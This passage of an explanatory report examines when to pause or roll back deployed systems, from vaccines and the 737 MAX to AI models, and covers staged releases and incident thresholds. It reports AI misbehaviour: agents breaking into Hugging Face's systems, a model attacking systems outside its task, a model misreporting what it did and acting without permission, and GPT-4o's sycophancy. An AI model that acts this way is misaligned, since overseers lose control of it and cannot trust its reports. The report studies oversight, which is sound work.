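That defence is much weaker in poor countries. Rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide, or roughly 45 for every 10,000 births. If the vaccine had prevented only a tenth of those deaths, it would have saved more children than it killed, even if every extra case of intussusception had been fatal. The same failure rate can therefore justify withdrawal in one country and continued use in another. A safer vaccine, RotaTeq, eventually followed, but too late to help children who caught rotavirus in the meantime. A trial of 71,725 infants found no statistically significant risk of intussusception from RotaTeq (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*).

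### Six clots in 6.8 million doses

On April 13, 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) cites six cases of a severe blood clot in the brain combined with a low platelet count among more than 6.8 million doses, or about 0.9 cases per million doses.

By that number alone, the pause looks like a mistake. If every case had been fatal and no other vaccine had existed, a ten-day delay would have done more harm than good for anyone whose chance of dying of COVID-19 in those ten days was above roughly one in a million. Hundreds of Americans were dying of it every day that month, so the average unvaccinated adult's risk was well above that.

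But many people could take a different vaccine, which made the pause much less harmful. The agencies also couldn't know how many cases doctors had missed. The known cases were mostly in women under 50, who therefore faced a higher-than-average risk from the vaccine and a lower risk from COVID-19 than older people did. The clots also needed unusual treatment. According to Pharmacy Times, the Food and Drug Administration wanted doctors to know this, which could help people who had already had the vaccine. A warning without a pause might have achieved some of that, but it would probably have drawn less attention.

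The agencies lifted the pause on April 23. Some critics had called it a distraction from the push to vaccinate more people, and another worry was that it would put people off vaccines altogether. In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) tested this with online surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated adults before, during and after the pause. The share who were hesitant or opposed rose by 0.7 percentage points per day before the pause and 0.4 points per day during it, then levelled off.

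This is reassuring but not decisive. Only about 5 to 7% of the people who saw the surveys took part, and there was no comparison group without a pause. The share of unvaccinated people who are hesitant also tends to rise anyway, because the willing ones get vaccinated and leave the group. In some groups, including Latino and Asian respondents, hesitancy had been falling but began to rise when the pause started. Salmon and colleagues also found that people whom the pause made more reluctant were more reluctant about all the vaccines, not only Johnson & Johnson's.

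Europe allows a better comparison because only some countries there paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* finds no significant difference in later vaccination between countries that paused and those that didn't. A pause in Germany may also have worried people in other countries, and the comparison would miss that effect. Still, neither study supports keeping a suspect product in use mainly to protect public confidence.

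### The aircraft that kept flying

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, a software function that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew switched off the motor that MCAS controls and landed safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration says it concluded from this that an average crew could handle the failure (FAA 2022). On November 7 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling it, as an interim measure while Boeing changed the software.

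In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Democratic staff, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, expecting a fix by July 2019.

Fifteen crashes may sound like an overwhelming reason to ground the fleet, but most of them would have happened long after the fix. The decision in December concerned only the next seven months. If all 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, 15 crashes come to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. With deliveries continuing, about 380 aircraft on average would have flown during those months, or 220 aircraft-years in total. The projection therefore implied about a 2% chance of another crash before July. (If the fleet took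 many years to reach its full size, the implied risk was higher.)

That figure depended on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to react properly. In the table, only that assumption changes.

| Crews that fail to react properly | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 69% |

The FAA already had evidence against the first row. One of the two crews known to have faced the fault had crashed, which would happen only about 2% of the time if one crew in 100 failed. At a U.S. House hearing in December 2019, committee chair Peter DeFazio spoke of a 50% success rate. That figure probably exaggerates the danger, because investigators examined the earlier flight only after the next one had crashed, and crews who quickly dealt with the same fault elsewhere may have left no record. But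 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and considered the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, later expressed concern that the pilots in both crashes had not reacted as the design's hazard assessments assumed.

FAA officials defended the decision at the hearing. Earl Lawrence said the agency had issued the November order because the risk was not acceptable. Stephen Dickson, who took over the agency after the crashes, pointed to problems with maintenance and crew performance on the Lion Air flight. Representative Sam Graves put much of the blame on training standards and warned against "knee-jerk reactions". These arguments are good reasons to improve maintenance and training, but in the meantime crews with the existing training were going to fly the aircraft.

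On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. A briefing paper for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) notes that the pilots had cut off the electric trim, as the emergency checklist instructed. The partial restriction had prevented less loss than the FAA believed. The fleet had also grown by almost 150 aircraft since the first crash, exposing more people to the fault. Stopping deliveries would have avoided this added exposure without grounding any aircraft already in use.

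Dozens of airlines and regulators grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA said on March 12 that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". But engineers in its Seattle office had recommended grounding, and The Independent reports that one made an unfinished estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. That implies a risk of about 1.4% over the three days the FAA waited, or less once most of the world's fleet had stopped flying. Grounding at once would have meant three more days of disruption for the 74 aircraft that US airlines operated. A crash would have killed well over a hundred people, so grounding at once seems the better choice.

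The agency's defenders can reasonably reply that some data suggested the crashes were unrelated (Wallace, *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*). AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* describes the delay as waiting for better data, not overruling anyone. That data arrived quickly, on March 13, when satellite tracks and a part from the wreckage linked the crashes, and the FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. But the agency had been waiting for proof of a link, when a fairly likely link was enough to justify grounding. The government's inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, and recommended that it document how it makes such decisions (HSToday).

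The review took far longer than planned. In November 2018, a Boeing official expected to finish the software fix in about six weeks, but the aircraft returned to service two years later, after the FAA had also dealt with faults that played no part in either crash. An operator that estimates $G$ and $L$ for a short review should check whether its decision would still make sense if the review took ten times as long.

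### Stopping a system that is safer than its alternative

In each of these cases, stopping meant going back to something that also had risks. Those risks matter most when an AI system is safer than what it replaces. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND used hundreds of possible futures to compare policies for introducing driverless cars. One policy allowed the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75 or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their result that the earlier introduction saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

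RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of 35,200 US road deaths in a year. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers took over all driving on the first day and never improved, they would save 3,520 lives a year, or about 106,000 in 30 years. Most of a saving in the hundreds of thousands therefore has to come from cars that become much safer and spread widely. So early release gains less if the cars would improve just as fast in testing. It could even lead to more deaths than waiting if an early disaster turned the public against the cars for a decade.

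Waymo has since passed the 75% mark for injury crashes on city streets, but hasn't been shown to have passed it for deaths. If human drivers took over the roughly 4 million miles its cars drive each week, there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week. Stopping the whole fleet would therefore reduce injuries only if a newly discovered defect caused more crashes than that. The threshold is somewhat lower if we count passengers who would take a bus or stay at home instead. This is a strong argument against a complete shutdown, but not against California's freeway order, which left the street service running.

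In the cost rule, $L$ is a net loss, so we subtract the fallback's own failures. Suppose a hospital uses AI to find urgent cases among its scans. The AI misses 5 a week when it works properly and would miss 30 if it had a suspected defect, while doctors working without it miss 15. Switching it off causes 10 extra misses a week if it is fine and prevents 15 if it is defective, so the hospital should switch it off when the probability of the defect exceeds 10/25, or 40%. If the doctors have lost practice and now miss 25, the threshold rises to 80%, so keeping them in practice lets the hospital act on much weaker evidence.

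### Who gains and who bears the risk

Adding up harms and benefits can hide that they fall on different people. An infant who gets a vaccine takes the risk and also receives most of the protection. A road worker gains little from a robotaxi that enters a closed lane, and never agreed to the risk. If the cars prevent ten deaths among passengers and cause two among road workers, they save eight lives overall, but the workers can fairly object that protecting passengers does not by itself justify the risk to workers. The operator should then look for a restriction that protects the workers, even if passengers lose more from it than a simple count of lives would justify.

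The people who decide also rarely face the full costs. If $L$ is 20 times $G$, the right threshold is about 5%. A company that loses all of $G$ when it pauses but would bear only a tenth of $L$ has a threshold of 33% if it considers only its own losses. A regulator whom the public blames for accidents but not for lost benefits may count only a tenth of $G$, and would act at 0.5%. Both can claim that their choice is a neutral reading of the same failures. Liability for harm would bring the company's threshold closer to the right one, and a duty to publish the expected cost of a suspension would do the same for the regulator's.

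## How are rollback triggers set in practice?

A *rollback trigger* is a rule, written before any failures occur, that specifies which observations will lead to which restriction or reversal of a deployment. Deciding this in advance gives companies and regulators less room to favour their own interests. Most existing triggers come from ordinary software, where they detect crashes and slow responses.

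### Releasing a new version in stages

In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. Engineers call this early stage a *canary*. The operator increases the share if the new version does no worse than the old one, and otherwise returns everyone to the old version.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber can automate this. Its example takes five days.

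| Day | New version | Comparison group on the old version | Everyone else, also on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both groups use the app at the same time, so a difficult day affects both, and the operator doesn't need to know the baseline failure rate in advance. The groups also have to grow at the same rate. If only the new version's group grew, and day 4 was difficult for everyone, day 4 would make up a larger share of that group's sessions than of the other group's, and the new version would look worse than it was.

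A sequential test monitors measures such as the share of sessions in which the app crashes. It averages over many possible sizes of change. When the test finds a significant difference, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can restore the old version.

One user can produce many sessions, and twenty crashes on one faulty phone are not twenty independent failures. The Uber team therefore divides users at random into ten groups and recalculates the average with each group left out in turn. If $\bar X$ is the overall average and $\bar X_{(r)}$ is the average without group $r$, the estimated variance is

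$$\frac{9}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\left(\bar X_{(r)}-\bar X\right)^2$$

The team checked this correction by comparing two groups hourly for a week, with both groups on the same version. The test gave too many false alarms when it treated every session as independent. With the correction, the chance of a false alarm during the week stayed below 5%.

The simplest way to decide when to expand a rollout is to follow a fixed timetable like the one above. The rollout can also expand once there is enough data to detect a difference of a chosen size, or at a speed that depends on the estimated risk.

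A fixed timetable catches frequent failures but not rare ones. Suppose an AI agent does 100,000 runs a day, and its new version does 1,000 of them on the first day and 5,000 on the second. A defect that causes one failure in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of causing no failures on the first day, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of causing none by the end of the second. A full release would have produced about 100 failures on the first day.

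If the defect instead triples a failure rate of 1 per 100,000, the expected number of failures in the new version's 76,000 runs over the first four days rises from 0.8 to 2.3. The release will usually be complete before anyone can detect the rise. A single reliable check needs 392,000 runs, which would take eight days at half the traffic and more than a year at 1%. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring after the release.

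### What a cloud provider's alarms watch

Cloud services can include automatic rollback. SageMaker AI, Amazon's service for running AI models, moves all traffic back to the old version if an alarm goes off during a set period around an update, according to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*.

One sample alarm averages request errors over ten-minute periods and uses the two most recent periods, with a threshold of 1 but no stated unit. If the average is a share of requests, it can never exceed 1 and the alarm will never go off, so the unit is worth checking before copying the sample. Another alarm goes off when response times, measured over five-minute periods, exceed 100 milliseconds.

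The first alarm pools the errors of both versions, which makes a bad update hard to see. A new version that handles 5% of requests and fails on 20% of them adds only about one percentage point to the combined error rate. Errors in the old version can also trigger the alarm and cancel an update that would have fixed them. AWS suggests watching only the new version in that case. Both sample alarms treat missing data as harmless, so a version that stops sending measurements won't set them off. Updates roll back automatically only if the operator has set up alarms.

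These samples also detect only technical errors, so a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 80 milliseconds would pass both measures. Operators can add their own measures, but someone first has to define the failure and find a way to detect it.

*Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's guidance for its agencies, recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance. For all other failures, it recommends that a person analyse the problem and decide what to do. This division seems sensible, because software reacts faster than people but only to failures defined in advance.

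### When going back is the wrong response

A rise in failures doesn't always come from the latest update. Customers may have changed their habits, in which case an older version would probably do no better. A sensor may also be sending corrupted data, and retraining would then fit the model to bad data.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate conditions for each response. The system retrains a model only if a detector has found a change, enough correct answers have arrived to learn from, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but one of these conditions is not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model running.

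A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old model stands by. The system goes back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if the incoming data look corrupted, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. To stay in place, the new model also has to show some improvement. If it alone is right in $a$ cases and the old model alone is right in $b$, it needs

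$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}} \geq 1$$

A split of 60 cases to 45 gives a result of 1.46, which keeps the new model in place, while 55 to 50 gives 0.49, which triggers a rollback to the old model.

Unlike this rule, Uber's timetable advances the new version unless the test finds harm, so it favours the new version when data are scarce. Favouring the old version, as this rule does, seems the better default for an agent that could do serious damage. Uber's rule suits low-risk changes, such as a new button in an app.

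Sadeghian and colleagues compared their system with six simpler policies on 13 streams of data, including electricity, weather and flight records, with mixed results. When the scoring penalized retraining no more heavily than one wrong prediction, a policy that retrained readily always had the best average score. Removing the trial stages, and with them the rollbacks, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. One likely reason is that the trial stages keep the outdated model in use longer. With the default settings, the first stage lasts about 2,300 predictions, and the outdated model makes 80% of them.

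When retraining was expensive, the cautious system beat three of the simpler policies at once on four streams, though only within a limited range of costs. But on the stream of corrupted data that the researchers designed to show the value of rollback, it lost to policies that simply retrained.

These scores count every wrong prediction equally, so they understate the value of a trial stage for a system that might delete a customer's records. They do show that a cautious release can cause failures by keeping a worse model in service for longer.

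Rollbacks can also fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to the skills of simulated robots. When a new version went wrong after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of scenarios. They also tested six rounds of upgrades. When each new version immediately replaced the old one, 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With checks, a trial period and monitoring, there were none, but the share of tasks that succeeded fell from 72.9% to 67.4%.

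That figure may not apply to chatbots or office agents, but their rollbacks can fail too. A new version may have saved files in a form that the old one can't read, or other software may have come to depend on the new version. If an alarm catches 95% of bad versions and the rollback works 80% of the time, only 76% of bad versions are caught and successfully rolled back. Operators should therefore rehearse rollbacks.

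### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company worried about the effect on users' mental health.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the testers' list of things to check, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and user data than to the testers' concerns, and released the model.

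The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

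People at OpenAI read the feedback and made a judgement. The company's account contains no count of sycophantic answers and no threshold that the model had crossed.

A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the model's training reward signals. A model that has learned to win users' approval will get good ratings however many people take part.

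OpenAI afterwards promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates earlier.

This is a good commitment, but it needs a limit, because testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens. Suppose 5% of updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a bad update from 5% to 12%. A 12% chance doesn't justify abandoning the update, but it easily justifies delaying it for a week while the old version keeps working.

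The operator can use that week to count how often the behavior behind the testers' unease occurs. The testers write down what bothers them, and other people label conversations for it without knowing which version produced them. If the fault appears in 5% of the old version's conversations and 15% of the new one's, 400 conversations from each version would be plenty to show the difference.

### A paused training run and a withheld model

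In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which aims to make models act as their developers intend. It restarted a large training run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller ones in September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

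Acting on one incident was reasonable here because it revealed a kind of behaviour that could recur in other training runs and seriously harm outsiders.

OpenAI has published a relevant threshold, based on a model's capabilities rather than how often it fails. It requires stronger safeguards for models that are "Critical" in cybersecurity, such as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements when it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The FAA, by contrast, waited for confirmation after the second 737 MAX crash.

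The company also said that it had strengthened its alignment thresholds, but gave no values. It reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack systems outside its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The announcement omits the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate. That bound would be about 10% for 30 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

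When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it added monitoring to all uses in which the model operates other software (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The monitor can stop a task when an action looks unauthorised, and in ChatGPT the user may then have to review the action. This is a very small rollback trigger, because one suspicious action stops one task and the model keeps running for everyone else. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

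On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) gives two reasons. The model sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside services when that could be unsafe.

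None of these reports gives a score or the threshold used. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, both welcomed the decision. Barez notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained its criteria for staying in scope, and Baronchelli adds that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

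The decision to scrap the launch is easier to defend than a rollback would have been on the same evidence, because nobody yet depended on the new model and its predecessor was less than a month old. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the new model did worse than its predecessor in both areas. A rule that each version must be at least as safe as the last prevents a slow decline over many releases, but it needs a margin for chance. If two versions are equally safe, the new one will score worse on a given test about half the time, and worse on at least one of two independent tests about 75% of the time.

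### Legal thresholds for serious incidents

Laws on AI incidents mostly determine when a company must report one, and leave it to the company to decide whether to roll back. A US bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Any rollback trigger depends on that ability, but someone still has to decide when to use it.

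*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the reporting rules as they stood in April 2026. The EU's AI Act recognises four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. All four require harm to have already occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "serious", and a developer who sees only conversations may be unable to tell whether anyone's health has suffered.

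California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, is more precise about catastrophes. An incident reaches the law's thresholds if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if harm follows. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts even without confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that a data breach could cause documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still fall below both thresholds.

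The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms fall between these two. Their thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000. Firms also have to count incidents with the same root cause together.

Gomez and colleagues then built their own framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Its eight criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether earlier incidents had the same cause, how severe the harm was and whether it was irreversible. They applied it to ten incidents to see at which step, and on what evidence, it would have raised an alarm. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three were discarded.

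The framework worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used an AI coding tool. Harms that build up slowly were much harder to handle. At one point, people were using the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but escalation required a 4, so a rule that judges one event at a time would never have triggered escalation, however many images there were. Grouping the images by their common cause allowed the framework to escalate the case.

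The paper is more convincing about this gap than about the proposed remedy. When the team used the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the Grok case nor a similar case about psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, so calling them severe took some judgement. The team also tested its own framework on incidents it had chosen.

Psychological harm has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. A rule that raises an alarm whenever such users exist would do so every week. Gomez and colleagues propose acting on abnormal increases instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

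Chance would typically move a count of 500,000 by only about 700, so classification errors matter far more. If the software that identifies these users wrongly flags one person in 10,000, it adds about 70,000 to the count. A rule based on increases also permits whatever level of harm already exists, so an operator also needs an absolute limit and has to justify it by more than the product's own history.

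### One trigger, written out

Suppose the agent that does 100,000 runs a day manages companies' files. Its operator accepts one failure per 100,000 runs but not three, and writes the following rule before releasing an update.

| Element | Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | A failure is a run that changes or deletes a file outside the assigned task, even if nobody complains | Arguing afterwards about what counts | Checking runs that drew no complaint |
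| Exposure | All runs of the current version, from server logs | Mistaking growth in use for a decline in safety | Separate records for each version |
| Baseline | One failure per 100,000 runs, from the old version's last 90 days | Lowering the standard after a bad week | A new estimate whenever the mix of tasks changes |
| Boundary | CUSUM score of 3 for a warning, 5 for a rollback | Reacting to chance, or explaining away a real rise | 13 or 14 false warnings and one or two false rollbacks a year |
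| Cases that bypass counting | One permanent loss of data, or a near miss that only one safeguard stopped | Waiting for a second disaster | Some restrictions over one-off events |
| Action | At 3, stop expanding and investigate. At 5, restore the old version. In bypass cases, remove the permission to delete from every copy | Shutting down everything because of a limited fault | Building and rehearsing several responses |
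| Decision-maker | Software acts at 5 and in bypass cases. The head of safety decides on warnings | Pressure from people with sales targets | Some needless rollbacks that a person would have stopped |
| Deadline | 24 hours to decide on a warning. Without a decision, the new version goes back to 5% of traffic | Waiting one more day, repeatedly | Some hasty decisions |
| Restart | Engineers reproduce the fault, run 300 varied cases without it and release again from 1% | Trusting a repair that doesn't work | A longer wait for the new version |

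The boundary is the agent's CUSUM (cumulative sum) score, which rises by 1.10 with each failure. The operator should choose the two levels by weighing the harm of a needless rollback against the harm of a late one.

Automatic action matters most when a defect causes frequent failures. If the update fails once in 1,000 runs, the score passes 5 at the fifth failure, after about 72 minutes at full traffic. A manager who then took a day to decide would allow about 100 more failures. If the update has only tripled the failure rate, the score takes more than three days to reach 5, and waiting another day adds about three failures. An operator who worries about needless rollbacks could therefore leave the decision to a person if the score took more than a day to reach 5 and none of the failures was severe.

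The bypass needs a precise list of qualifying events, or staff will argue about whether a near miss counts while the agent keeps its permissions. "Only one safeguard stopped it" is a better criterion than "could have been serious" because engineers can check it in the logs.

This rule would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it counts only failures that its writers anticipated. The operator could also let any two trained testers together hold a release for a week without having to give a number. To catch small harms that accumulate, the operator could group failures by cause each month and investigate any cause behind ten or more, whatever the score. Both additions take staff time, and the second works only if staff classify causes consistently.

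The restart condition is the most likely to annoy customers, who may wait weeks for a version they liked. But repairs can fail, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after each of three sets of changes. By the rule of three, even 300 clean cases under the conditions that caused the fault are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. The new release should therefore start from 1% of traffic, even when the engineers are sure of their repair.

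## How could an outsider check the counts and the triggers?

A rollback trigger protects people only if the operator counts failures honestly and rolls the system back when the count reaches the limit. Regulators, insurers and customers usually can't check either, because the operator keeps the logs. They can consult public records of AI incidents, but those records don't measure whether an operator does these things.

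### What a public database measures

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press reports, contains the failures that somebody noticed, wrote about and entered. The number of entries about a system is therefore roughly

$$\text{entries} = \text{exposure} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures recorded}$$

Suppose a chatbot's use doubles, its failure rate halves, and the share of its failures covered by the press triples. The number of entries triples, even though the chatbot has become safer.

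The share recorded also depends on what editors look for. The database added 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). About 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch has one entry for Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California, while Waymo counted 13 cars in its recall report.

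Readers don't always heed such warnings. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the database's blog called deepfake fraud a default business model, and four days later the Guardian ran a headline saying a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

The paper also tests how much the database reveals about driverless cars by comparing it with California's mandatory collision reports. Using each source separately, it sorts every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases matched in only 15.3% of months.

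Some matches would happen by chance. Two series that each spend half their months in the same phase, for unrelated reasons, would coincide there in a quarter of all months. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been. Given how often each series was in each phase, chance would produce 9.7% agreement here, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

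A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Part of the mismatch was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while companies reported collisions in every month, so those months could never match. Of the roughly 39 remaining months, 13 matched, compared with about 8 expected by chance. (These figures are approximate because the paper counts 85 shared months, but its stated dates cover only 74.) Slow reporting doesn't explain the rest of the mismatch. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it to no more than 0.20.

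Even if the database had agreed well with the mandatory reports, that would not have shown that it tracks the failure rate, because the mandatory reports are also counts and rise when companies drive more. Mileage was known from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the number of database incidents was flat and the rate per mile seemed to fall, although that decline could be chance ($p = 0.27$).

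The paper's remedy is to have experts interpret the entries. Its example correctly identifies two turning points for the company Cruise: its expansion in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But anyone who follows the industry already knew about both, so the example is weak evidence that a panel could identify turning points for a new kind of system.

### Learning from voluntary complaints

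A database of complaints about one particular system can support firmer conclusions if we know something about who complains. Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the probability that a user files a report divided by the probability that a user suffers harm. If 1,000 users suffer harm and the database receives 100 reports, the ratio is 0.1. Mistaken reports count too, so the ratio can exceed 1.

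A group can be overrepresented among complaints because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. The two effects multiply, which gives

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{share of reports} \,/\, \text{share of users}}{\text{group's report-to-incidence ratio} \,/\, \text{overall ratio}}$$

In the earlier loan example, a group was overrepresented among complaints by a factor of 1.75, and its ratio of complaints to people harmed was at most 1.25 times the average, so its relative risk was at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. To see why, suppose 10,000 people apply, 2,000 of them from the group. Of all applicants, 1,000 are harmed and 100 complain, including 35 from the group. The overall ratio is 0.1, so the group's is at most 0.125, and its 35 complaints imply that at least 280 of its members were harmed. That is at least 14% of the group, compared with 10% of all applicants. The outsider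 doesn't need to know how many people were harmed, because any total gives the same minimum of 1.4.

Dai and colleagues first applied their method to American reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of the reports. One of their sequential tests, based on betting, would have identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Young men get myocarditis more often than other people even without the vaccine, so their share of the reports could not by itself prove that the vaccine was to blame.

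The team had no real mortgage complaints, so it simulated them from 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. When every rejected applicant complained, the betting test found a group overrepresented by a factor of more than 1.2 after 519 complaints on average. The first group it identified had about 1.65 times the average risk. With the threshold raised to 1.8, the test needed almost 10,000 complaints.

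The simulations also show that the assumption about reporting is easily violated. Under the three patterns of complaining tested, the highest report-to-incidence ratios for any group were 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average, all well over 1.25. If a group with a ratio of 2.7 times the average were overrepresented 1.75 times, its true risk could be only 0.65 times the average. The betting test did better in the simulations than this worst case suggests, since the groups it identified first had high true risks under all three patterns.

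The same calculation could help outsiders during a staged release. If the operator assigns 20% of users at random to a new version, and those users file 35% of the complaints, the gap is unlikely to arise because they complain more readily. The new version's users would be suffering harm at more than twice the rate of the old version's. An outsider needs only the complaints, the version each one concerns and each version's share of use, which an operator could publish without revealing any conversations.

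### When most flags are false

An operator with millions of conversations can't have people read them all, so it often has another AI model judge which ones are failures. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are failures, and the judge flags 90% of the failures and 0.5% of the acceptable conversations.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable | 999,900 | 5,000 |

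About 98% of the flags are false, and the share of conversations flagged is 51 times the true failure rate. If the true rate doubled, the number of flags would rise by only about 90, and chance alone typically changes such a count by about 70.

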